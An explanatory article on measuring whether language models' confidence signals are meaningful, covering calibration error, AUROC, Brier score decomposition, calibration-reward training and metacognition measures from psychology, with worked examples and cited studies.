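# Is a language model's confidence meaningful? The calibration, metacognition and uncertainty traditions

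## What a confidence signal is and two ways to score it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It nearly always answers when asked a question, and its wrong answers tend to read as fluently as its right ones. A confidence signal is therefore useful to anyone who relies on the answers. It is any number or phrase that comes with an answer and that people read as how likely the answer is to be right, such as "87% sure" or "I think".

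Software already acts on confidence signals. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) describes systems that withhold an answer when confidence is low, routers that send the question elsewhere, and safety pipelines that call in a human reviewer. These uses depend on confidence being lower when the answer is wrong. Researchers have tested whether it is in work on calibration, metacognition (the psychologists' word for knowledge about one's own knowledge) and uncertainty. All three traditions start with a set of questions, the model's answers, a confidence signal for each answer, and a correctness label that marks each answer right or wrong. The label may come from an answer key, text matching, a human or another model acting as judge.

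### Where the signal comes from

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, these probabilities convert directly into confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) takes the probabilities of the four option letters, rescales them to sum to one, and uses the largest as the model's confidence. If A's rescaled probability is 0.70, the answer is A and the confidence is 0.70.

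A free-text answer runs over several tokens, so someone has to combine their probabilities. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean:

$$c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln \ell_i\right)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th of $m$ tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 multiply to 0.32, and their geometric mean is about 0.69. The mean keeps long answers from looking doubtful merely because they are long. It does nothing about a deeper difficulty, which is that the probability belongs to a string of words and the same claim can take many strings. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". A model certain of the fact may still divide its probability between the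 two wordings. This is probably why Terranova and colleagues got such different results in the two settings. Across 23 open models, token probabilities matched accuracy better than any other signal on multiple-choice questions. In free text, which they tried on a few mid-sized models, token probabilities matched it slightly worse than the models' own hedging phrases did.

Token probabilities are also often unavailable. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, requests can include log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) only if the reasoning effort is set to "none", and GPT-6 Astra does not offer that setting.

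Verbalized confidence is confidence that the model states in words or as a number when asked. Getting it takes one short prompt, but the model must be able to follow instructions. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) dropped the plain form of this method because models fresh from pre-training handled it badly. Confidence stated in words must also be converted into numbers. Terranova and colleagues had crowdworkers in seven languages mark the lowest and highest confidence they thought was expressed in 560 hedged answers, and Japanese speakers saw less certainty in the strongest phrases than speakers of the other languages did.

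Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced how a model produces a stated percentage. The network gathers information about confidence from the answer's tokens, stores it at the first position after the answer, and later uses it to produce the stated number. This information explains a good deal of the variation in that number that token probabilities don't. Verbalized confidence is therefore more than a readout of token probabilities, though that alone doesn't make it accurate. Kadavath and colleagues also use a hybrid called P(True), in which they show the model its own proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and take the probability the model assigns to "True".

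A different approach is to ask the same question repeatedly. Language models usually choose their tokens with some randomness, so ten runs can give several answers. The share that goes to the most common answer serves as confidence, so if seven of the ten answers are identical, confidence is 0.7. This concentration on one answer is generally called output consistency. With ten samples, the score can change only in steps of 0.1, and each question takes ten times as much computation. Free-text answers also require a rule for when two wordings count as the same answer. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues search for ten likely answers instead of sampling at random, group those with the same meaning, and add up the probabilities in each group, so their measure is also related to token probability.

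Finally, researchers can get a confidence signal from inside the network by using a probe. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) defines a probe as a small classifier trained on a model's frozen internal activations, the numbers the network computes on its way to an output. Researchers run the model on many questions, record the activations, label the answers, and fit the classifier to predict the labels. Sarfati and colleagues trained one probe on 11,835 attempts at 3,945 forecasting questions. What a probe estimates depends on the labels. Sarfati and colleagues used labels for whether the forecast was correct. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) used labels for whether ten sampled answers would disagree, so their probe predicts inconsistency and relates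 to correctness only indirectly.

Access to the model tends to determine which signal a study uses. Of the 27 confidence methods that *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares, 11 need only the model's text and 16 need its internals. Ghosh and colleagues measured several signals on the same questions and found that raw verbalized confidence hardly correlated with the others (a pooled rank correlation of 0.086, where 1 is identical ordering). They tested small models, with at most 7 billion parameters. Even so, extending a result from one kind of signal to another requires separate evidence.

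### Crossing confidence with correctness

Suppose models A and B each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.80. Model B gives a confidence of 0.95 to 75 of its answers, of which 70 are right, and 0.60 to the other 25, of which 10 are right.

The simplest way to look at a confidence signal is a table with four cells. It requires a cut point, the value at which graded confidence divides into high and low. With the cut point at 0.90, model B's table is:

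| Model B | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | a = 70 | b = 5 |
| Low confidence | c = 10 | d = 15 |

Cacioli computes two error rates from such a table, both of which are low for a useful signal. The share of wrong answers with high confidence is b/(b+d), here 5/20 = 0.25. The share of right answers with low confidence is c/(a+c), here 10/80 = 0.125.

Model A's table always has an empty row. If the cut point is 0.80 or lower, all 80 right and all 20 wrong answers count as high confidence, and if it is higher, they all count as low. Either way, one error rate is 1 and the other is 0. Cacioli keeps the two rates separate because blanket confidence and blanket doubt look equally uninformative in a summary score but have different remedies. A model that never expresses doubt might need a differently worded question, while one that doubts everything might need a different threshold.

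The choice of cut point can create or hide a difference between models. At 0.50, all of model B's answers count as high confidence and its table becomes identical to A's. Cacioli recommends stating the cut point with every result and choosing the one that the finished system will use. Some studies avoid the problem by asking the model to make a two-way choice, such as keeping or withdrawing its answer.

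### Calibration and the expected calibration error

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency: of answers given 80% confidence, 80% are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

No finite test can check this at every value of $p$. The usual substitute is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. The analyst sorts the $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and computes

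$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, acc is the fraction of them that are right, and conf is their average confidence. Zero is perfect.

All 100 of model A's answers fall into one bin, with accuracy 0.80 and confidence 0.80:

$$\text{ECE}_A = \frac{100}{100}\,|0.80 - 0.80| = 0$$

Model B fills two bins. In the upper one it is right 70 times out of 75, or 0.933, against a confidence of 0.95. In the lower one it is right 10 times out of 25, or 0.40, against 0.60:

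$$\text{ECE}_B = \frac{75}{100}\,|0.933 - 0.95| + \frac{25}{100}\,|0.40 - 0.60| = 0.0125 + 0.05 = 0.0625$$

Model B is overconfident in both bins, and most of its error comes from the lower one. A is the better model by ECE. On real data, ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Ghosh and colleagues' probe had an ECE of 0.034 with ten bins and 0.050 with fifteen, on the same 842 questions.

### Discrimination and AUROC

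Discrimination is how well a confidence signal separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Its usual measure is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows, as the cut point slides from high to low, what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong answers lie above it. The area beneath it has a simpler meaning: it is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, ties counting half. Pair every right answer with every wrong one, let $W$ be the number of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence and $T$ the number of ties, and

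$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{W + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{n_{\text{right}} \times n_{\text{wrong}}}$$

A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both models have 80 right and 20 wrong answers, which makes 1,600 pairs. For model A every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 800/1,600 = 0.5. Model B's pairs divide as follows:

| Right answer's confidence | Wrong answer's confidence | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 70 × 15 = 1,050 | 1,050 |
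| 0.95 | 0.95 | 70 × 5 = 350 | 175 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 10 × 15 = 150 | 75 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 10 × 5 = 50 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,600 | 1,300 |

Its AUROC is 1,300/1,600 = 0.8125. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. The AUROC of a single stated confidence averaged about 0.71 in mathematics and 0.74 in the other sciences. B's signal is good by that standard.

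Model A is perfectly calibrated, and it cannot say which answers to doubt. Someone with time to check 25 of its 100 answers has to pick them at random and can expect to find 5 of the 20 errors. With model B the same person checks the 25 answers marked 0.60 and finds 15. B's calibration is also easy to repair. Relabel 0.95 as 0.933 and 0.60 as 0.40, and its ECE on these questions falls to zero while its AUROC stays at 0.8125, because, as Sarfati and colleagues note, AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. No relabelling helps A, whose answers all carry the same number. (The Brier score, the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, responds to both properties at once.)

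Model A is an extreme case, but milder versions occur in practice. On the 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had every signal, verbalized confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among samples (0.033 against 0.068). Yet agreement had twice the resolution, a measure of how far accuracy differs between answers with different confidence. The models were right only about 28% of the time, and their calibrated verbalized confidence mostly stayed close to that average. Agreement is not always better at separating right answers from wrong ones, though. In the reasoning models that Del and colleagues tested, verbalized confidence did this better on average, with up to eight samples of each signal.

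Training can improve a model's calibration without making its confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) started with models that almost never stated a confidence below 0.5, even when wrong. When they trained one of them, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for calibration, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model had changed how often it stated each of a few common values until its average confidence matched its accuracy.

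Researchers in the calibration tradition test whether a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Those in the metacognition tradition test whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They borrow measures from psychology such as meta-d′, which puts the quality of confidence ratings on the same scale as task performance. Those in the uncertainty tradition measure how unsure the model is and test whether that uncertainty predicts errors. They often use semantic entropy, which measures how spread out the model's sampled answers are across different meanings.

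## The calibration tradition: do stated probabilities match frequencies?

Anyone can interpret a calibrated probability without knowing how the system behind it works. When a calibrated model gives 80% confidence, the chance of error is 20%, and a person can use that number directly in a decision. Suppose acting on a wrong answer costs $100 and an expert check costs $10. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 10%, so every answer with confidence below 90% goes to the expert. A score that only ranks answers does not show where to set that threshold by itself. Calibrated probabilities from different sources are also on the same scale, which helps when combining them. Guo and colleagues mention speech recognition, where engineers combine the outputs of a network and a separate language model, and self-driving cars, which should rely more on their other sensors when the pedestrian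 detector is unsure.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, make the broadest recent case for evaluating the calibration of language models. They compare two models that are each right 90% of the time, and prefer the one whose confidence indicates when it is likely to be wrong. Software agents now act on model output that no human reads. Researchers also use models to grade other models and to write training data, and in both cases they assume that the model's confidence means something. Measuring calibration takes only a confidence and a correctness label for each example, and most benchmarks could already supply both.

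That example requires more than calibration, though. Model A from the previous section is perfectly calibrated, but it assigns 0.80 to every answer, so its confidence doesn't distinguish the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Meteorologists faced the same problem long before language models existed, and they had a way of scoring forecasts that deals with it.

### Scoring the weather forecast

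In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for forecasts such as "70% chance of rain". For a yes-or-no outcome it is usually written as

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened (here, if the answer was right) and 0 if it did not. Lower is better.

The score gives a forecaster no reason to shade the truth. Suppose the real chance is $p$ and the forecaster announces $q$. The expected score is

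$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the first is zero only when $q = p$, so announcing the true probability gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. Under the absolute difference $|q-y|$, a forecaster facing a 70% chance of rain expects a penalty of 0.42 for announcing 70% but only 0.30 for announcing 100%.

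In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, split the Brier score into three parts. Sort the answers into groups that share a stated confidence. Group $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ answers, its confidence is $p_k$, and a fraction $a_k$ of its answers are right. Let $\bar{a}$ be the fraction right overall. By the same algebra as before, the mean squared gap inside a group is $(p_k-a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k)$. Averaged over the groups, $a_k(1-a_k)$ comes to $\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})$ minus the variance of the $a_k$ around $\bar{a}$. So

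$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k-\bar{a})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is the squared counterpart of ECE, and lower is better. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between groups, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the model's overall accuracy.

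Model B from the previous section had 75 answers at 0.95, of which 70 were right, and 25 at 0.60, of which 10 were right. Its three terms are

$$\text{reliability} = 0.75(0.95-0.933)^2 + 0.25(0.60-0.40)^2 = 0.0102$$

$$\text{resolution} = 0.75(0.933-0.80)^2 + 0.25(0.40-0.80)^2 = 0.0533$$

$$\text{uncertainty} = 0.80 \times 0.20 = 0.16$$

and its Brier score is 0.0102 − 0.0533 + 0.16 = 0.1169. Model A has a reliability and a resolution of zero, and scores 0.16. The verdict of ECE is reversed: B is the better forecaster, because what it gains in resolution is about five times what it loses in reliability.

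The statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg gave the same idea a more general form in 1983, under the name refinement. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if someone could reproduce the second's forecasts from the first's alone. Once B's labels are corrected to 0.933 and 0.40, B is more refined than A, because replacing both numbers with 0.80 gives A's forecasts, but A's forecasts can't be turned back into B's. The least refined calibrated forecaster gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day.

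Forecasters were using resolution, which measures something close to discrimination, decades before anyone computed an ECE for a language model. Resolution differs from AUROC in how it treats an inverted signal. A signal with its highest values on the wrong answers would have an AUROC below 0.5 but could still have high resolution, because the inversion worsens the reliability term instead.

The Brier score also has a weakness, because its uncertainty term changes with accuracy. The term is 0.25 for a model that is right half the time and 0.0475 for one that is right either 95% or 5% of the time. Kadavath and colleagues saw this effect on programming problems. Their smallest models almost never wrote working code, so low confidence on every answer gave them excellent Brier scores. Comparing Brier scores is safest when the accuracies are close.

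### From image classifiers to language models

Guo and colleagues brought calibration to wide attention in machine learning by comparing old neural networks with new ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, a five-layer network designed in 1998 had an ECE of 0.049. A modern 110-layer network was more accurate but had an ECE of 0.165, because its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Increasing depth or width made calibration worse.

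Guo and colleagues explain the overconfidence by the difference between the loss that training minimises and the error rate that engineers care about, though they do not claim to have shown cause and effect. Once a large network classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, the remaining way to lower the loss is to push its probabilities closer to 1. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the network was already overfitting the loss. Engineers who watch only the error rate will keep training during this period and end up with an overconfident network.

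Their remedy, temperature scaling, has one parameter. A network computes a raw score $z_k$ for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the scores by a number $T$ first:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. The analyst picks the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on held-out examples. On the 110-layer network, this cut the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013, and on the image datasets the method did better than others with many more parameters. The top-scoring option never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

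With two options, temperature scaling also preserves the order of the confidences across questions, so AUROC doesn't change. With more options, the order can shift a little. At $T = 2$, probabilities of 0.51, 0.49 and 0 on one question become 0.505, 0.495 and 0, while 0.63, 0.185 and 0.185 on another become 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26, so the second question's top probability drops below the first's. Temperature scaling corrects the confidence values, but it should not be expected to help a network distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

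Not every modern classifier is overconfident. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compare the networks Guo and colleagues studied with the better-calibrated ones in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), and attribute such differences to when training stops. Developers of image classifiers often keep training while the test loss rises, whereas developers of language models monitor the test loss closely and stop before it starts to rise.

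The first results for language models were poor. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, asked whether the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were well calibrated on question answering, and answered with "a relatively emphatic no". They then improved calibration by training the models further, adjusting the probabilities afterwards, and changing the inputs or candidate outputs.

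Kadavath and colleagues got a much better result two years later. They tested four models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from BIG Bench (a large collection of tasks) and several other benchmarks. Calibration depended heavily on the format of the questions. When they labelled the options with letters and read off the probabilities of the letters, so that each option was a single token, the largest models were close to calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with the addition of five worked examples to the prompt. Across the tasks in BIG Bench, they saw no clear relation between accuracy and calibration.

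The result was also fragile. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" sharply reduced both accuracy and calibration, and the largest model chose it too rarely even after twenty examples. The models were evidently better at comparing the listed answers than at judging whether any of them was right.

In the same paper they trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability of answering it correctly. They called this P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question they sampled 30 answers and trained the model on the share that were right. They reported AUROC and Brier scores together, and the pairs are instructive:

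| Test for the 52-billion-parameter model | Trained on trivia only: AUROC / Brier | Trained on four tasks: AUROC / Brier |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Predicting a passage's last word | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |

The model trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well by how likely it was to answer them correctly, but its probabilities were far off. Its Brier score of 0.431 on the last-word task was worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Calibration learned on one kind of question did not carry over to another, even where much of the discrimination did.

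### What post-training does to calibration

Those results are all for base models, which have only learned to predict text. Companies then train these models further to make them useful assistants, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues found that models were very poorly calibrated after RLHF. Reinforcement learning concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward, so the model's probabilities become too extreme. Using a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. Changing the temperature only stretches or compresses the probabilities, so the fix is an encouraging sign that they still carried information. But the experiment was brief, and Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature could undo.

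OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that post-training hurt the model's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it for the finding that this happens even when accuracy improves. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh reported in 2025, however, that chat models' probabilities, though badly calibrated, still help predict which multiple-choice answers are right.

If post-training spoils the token probabilities, an alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Katherine Tian and colleagues tried this in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023). According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), they found that after RLHF, models' stated confidences were better calibrated than their token probabilities. Miao Xiong and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models are overconfident when they state their confidence. The two findings are compatible,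 because Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities that post-training had already damaged, and stated confidence can be better calibrated than those and still be too high.

More recent work suggests that a model's stated probabilities can also leave out information present in its internal activations. Sarfati and colleagues studied an 8-billion-parameter model built to forecast world events. Its stated probabilities were overconfident, but a probe on its activations gave much better calibrated ones. The same was true of two larger models from another developer.

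### Calibration over meanings

The same answer can be worded in many ways, a problem that multiple-choice questions avoid. To measure calibration on open-ended questions, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning, usually with another language model. They treated the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the 50 responses as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for example, the largest group is right on 70% of the questions where its share is 70%.

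Nakkiran and colleagues' theory of when this should happen starts from proper scoring. Pre-training minimises the logarithmic score, a proper score that penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. If a base model gives its top answer 70% of the probability on questions where it is right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from the top answer on all of those questions would lower the loss. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower the loss. They then assume, with support from partial proofs, that training finds any such improvement that is easy for the network to learn.

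An adjustment is easy to learn only if the network can already predict, before writing anything, how its answers will be distributed. This is because a language model writes one token at a time, so to lower the chance of ending up at a particular answer, such as "Paris", it has to shift probabilities from the first token. It does not need to know which answer is correct. This gives three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Post-training that does not use a proper score may break calibration. Chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning first, may also break it, because the model often cannot predict its answer until the reasoning is done.

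They checked these predictions in more than 650 evaluations, on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of mathematics and trivia questions. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, regardless of size. Many post-trained models were not, and most of those were overconfident. A comparison of versions of Mistral-7B isolates the cause fairly well. Supervised training of the base model on example answers, which keeps the logarithmic score, left it reasonably well calibrated. Further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which drops that score, made its calibration much worse.

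With chain-of-thought, models were no longer well calibrated on mathematics. Base models were underconfident, which was less expected than overconfidence. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism by training a small add-on to predict a model's distribution of answers directly from the question. The models for which this worked best were also the best calibrated.

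This is the tradition's best account of where calibration comes from. It also shows that a model can be calibrated without distinguishing easy questions from hard ones. Model A, which gives every answer a confidence of 0.80, satisfies the theorem because no shift of that one value would lower the loss. The logarithmic score does reward making that distinction, but the theorem does not cover it. The theory also applies only to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, where popular writing often gives wrong answers.

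### Training a model to state calibrated confidence

Reasoning models learn mainly by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance earns nothing. Damani and colleagues add a Brier term. The model states an answer and a confidence $q$, and receives

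$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right. One might worry that a model could exploit this by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and attaching a confidence of zero, which satisfies the Brier term perfectly. It gains nothing by it. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the best confidence to state is $p$, and the expected reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which grows with $p$. The most promising answer is always the best choice.

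The argument fails for the logarithmic score, even though that score is proper. An answer that is sure to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average. The Brier term has a similar fault without the reward for correctness, because an answer that is sure to be wrong, given with zero confidence, then scores as well as one that is sure to be right, given with full confidence.

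Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model often had good reason to be unsure.

| Training and confidence signal on HotpotQA | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
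| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, probability of the answer's tokens | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Correctness reward, separate trained classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Correctness and Brier reward, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

The second row matches what we would expect from a model that claims near-total certainty about everything, because its ECE and Brier score both equal its error rate and its AUROC is at chance. With the Brier reward, the ECE drops to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy.

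Most of the fall in Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21 could be achieved without any discrimination between right and wrong answers. A model that is right 62.1% of the time and always gives 62.1% as its confidence has a Brier score of about 0.235. This model's AUROC of 0.69 shows that its confidence does discriminate to some extent, but the token probabilities have the highest AUROC in the table despite an ECE of 0.36. Damani and colleagues scored those probabilities without adjusting them. Temperature scaling or a similar relabelling might have closed a good part of the gap in calibration.

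The training also carried over partly to other subjects. On six datasets the model had not trained on, its ECE averaged 0.21, compared with 0.40 for the base model and 0.46 after training with the plain correctness reward. Its AUROC averaged 0.68. An average gap of 21 percentage points is still large for anyone who takes the stated confidences at face value. On unfamiliar datasets, the model could also give several incompatible answers to the same question in separate attempts, with confidences that added up to more than 1.

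Wang, Luo and colleagues identify one obstacle to this kind of training, which is that models' stated confidence bunches at a few high values. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces, and they show that the update to its tendency to state a given value is proportional to how often it already states that value. If a model says "30%" once in a hundred attempts, the push towards saying it more is at most a hundredth of the full range of the reward. They therefore add a round of supervised training beforehand. For each question they sample 50 responses and give each one a target confidence halfway between the share of responses that are right and its own correctness label (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model gets a question right 40% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 0.70 and a wrong one gets 0.20. They then balance the examples so that all target values appear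 equally often, and train the model's reasoning only on the right answers.

They tested Qwen3-8B on eight mathematics benchmarks, the subject of the training, and eight benchmarks from other areas:

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other areas | AUROC, other areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Supervised round only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
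| Brier reward only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Supervised round, then Brier reward | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

These figures complicate the previous section's finding that AUROC did not rise under a calibration reward, which comes from curves recorded during training. On the benchmarks afterwards, the same model with the same kind of reward had a clearly higher AUROC than before, so a Brier reward can improve discrimination as well as calibration. But calibration can also improve while discrimination gets worse. Outside mathematics, the supervised round alone nearly halved the ECE while AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612, a drop that can't be seen from the ECE alone.

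### Who measures discrimination, and who measures neither

Calibration researchers also consider discrimination. Kadavath and colleagues reported AUROC in 2022 and noted that it sometimes trades off against calibration. They found, for instance, that adding worked examples to a prompt helped a model judge its own answers mainly by improving calibration, and had less effect on AUROC. Damani and colleagues report AUROC alongside ECE throughout, as do Wang, Luo and colleagues, and Sarfati and colleagues treat the two as complementary.

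The complaint applies more strongly to the work that made calibration famous and the work that best explains it. Guo and colleagues judged their remedies mainly by ECE, alongside classification error and log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues base their argument on calibration error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense discuss AUROC, but they consider it less interpretable and less useful for deployment, and they want a calibration score added to every results table. If that score is ECE, a model can do well on it by stating its average accuracy every time, as they point out.

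Few figures of either kind have been published for leading commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found no calibration results, although each release reported dozens of other benchmarks. They present their review as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. The review also predates the GPT-6 models. Outside researchers can fill only part of the gap because GPT-6 Astra does not provide access to token probabilities, according to its developer guide. They can still measure the model's stated confidence and the consistency of its answers.

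## The metacognition tradition: can a model tell when it is right?

Psychologists usually study metacognition by having people answer a question and then rate how sure they are. They treat people's ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones as separate from their skill at the task. A student who is poor at algebra can be better than a strong student at recognizing which of their own answers are wrong.

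The separation matters for language models because the two weaknesses need different remedies. A model that lacks knowledge needs more training or access to reference material, while one that has the knowledge but expresses equal confidence in every answer needs a better confidence signal. Confusing the two also makes comparisons between models misleading. AUROC tends to rise as a model gets better at a task, so a new model can have a higher AUROC than an old one without being better at monitoring its own answers.

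Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, find this confusion in a well-known study by Justin Kruger and David Dunning. Kruger and Dunning reported in 1999 that the people who did worst on a test also misjudged their performance the most, and concluded that incompetence leaves people unable to notice it. Fleming and Lau reply that less skilled people should give noisier ratings even if they make full use of what they know. A single self-rating per person cannot show whether their self-assessment is worse than their lower skill alone would explain.

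### From feelings of knowing to metacognitive efficiency

The idea of a separate measure comes from memory research. In a typical experiment, people who cannot recall an answer predict whether they would recognise it if they saw it. In 1984 the psychologist Thomas Nelson compared ways of scoring such predictions and argued that a good score should have no "built-in relation" to how many answers people recognise. He recommended gamma, a rank correlation between confidence and correctness. Michael Masson and Caren Rotello later showed in simulations that gamma changes when people use higher or lower ratings throughout, so two groups can differ in gamma only because one gives higher confidence ratings.

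In 1990 Nelson and Louis Narens described metacognition as a system with two levels, one that does the task and one that oversees it. The overseeing level receives information about how the task is going, which they called monitoring, and sends back instructions such as "keep searching" or "give up", which they called control. A confidence rating comes from monitoring, and withholding an answer because confidence is low is an example of control.

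Susan Galvin and colleagues worked out much of the mathematics in 2003. They showed that in a two-choice task, skill at the task limits how well confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau used this result to build a practical measure, meta-d′, in 2012. Fleming and Lau then distinguished three properties that earlier studies had often conflated. Metacognitive bias is a general tendency to give high or low ratings. Metacognitive sensitivity is another name for discrimination. Metacognitive efficiency is sensitivity relative to the level that task performance allows.

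### Type-1 and type-2 decisions

These ideas rest on signal detection theory, a model of how an observer chooses between two options on noisy evidence. Suppose the observer must judge whether a sentence comes from speech or from writing. Each sentence gives the observer evidence $x$, with higher values favouring writing. The values for written and spoken sentences form two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the spoken curve is further to the left. The observer answers "written" whenever $x$ exceeds a fixed value, the criterion. This choice is called the type-1 decision, meaning a decision about the world.

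The distance between the centres of the two curves is the observer's task sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". Analysts estimate it from the answers:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of written sentences the observer calls "written", and the false-alarm rate is the share of spoken sentences the observer calls "written". The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.16)$ is about −1. An observer with a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16 therefore has a d′ of about 2. Someone who ignores the sentences and says "written" 90% of the time has two equal rates and a d′ of zero, because d′ measures skill separately from any preference for one answer.

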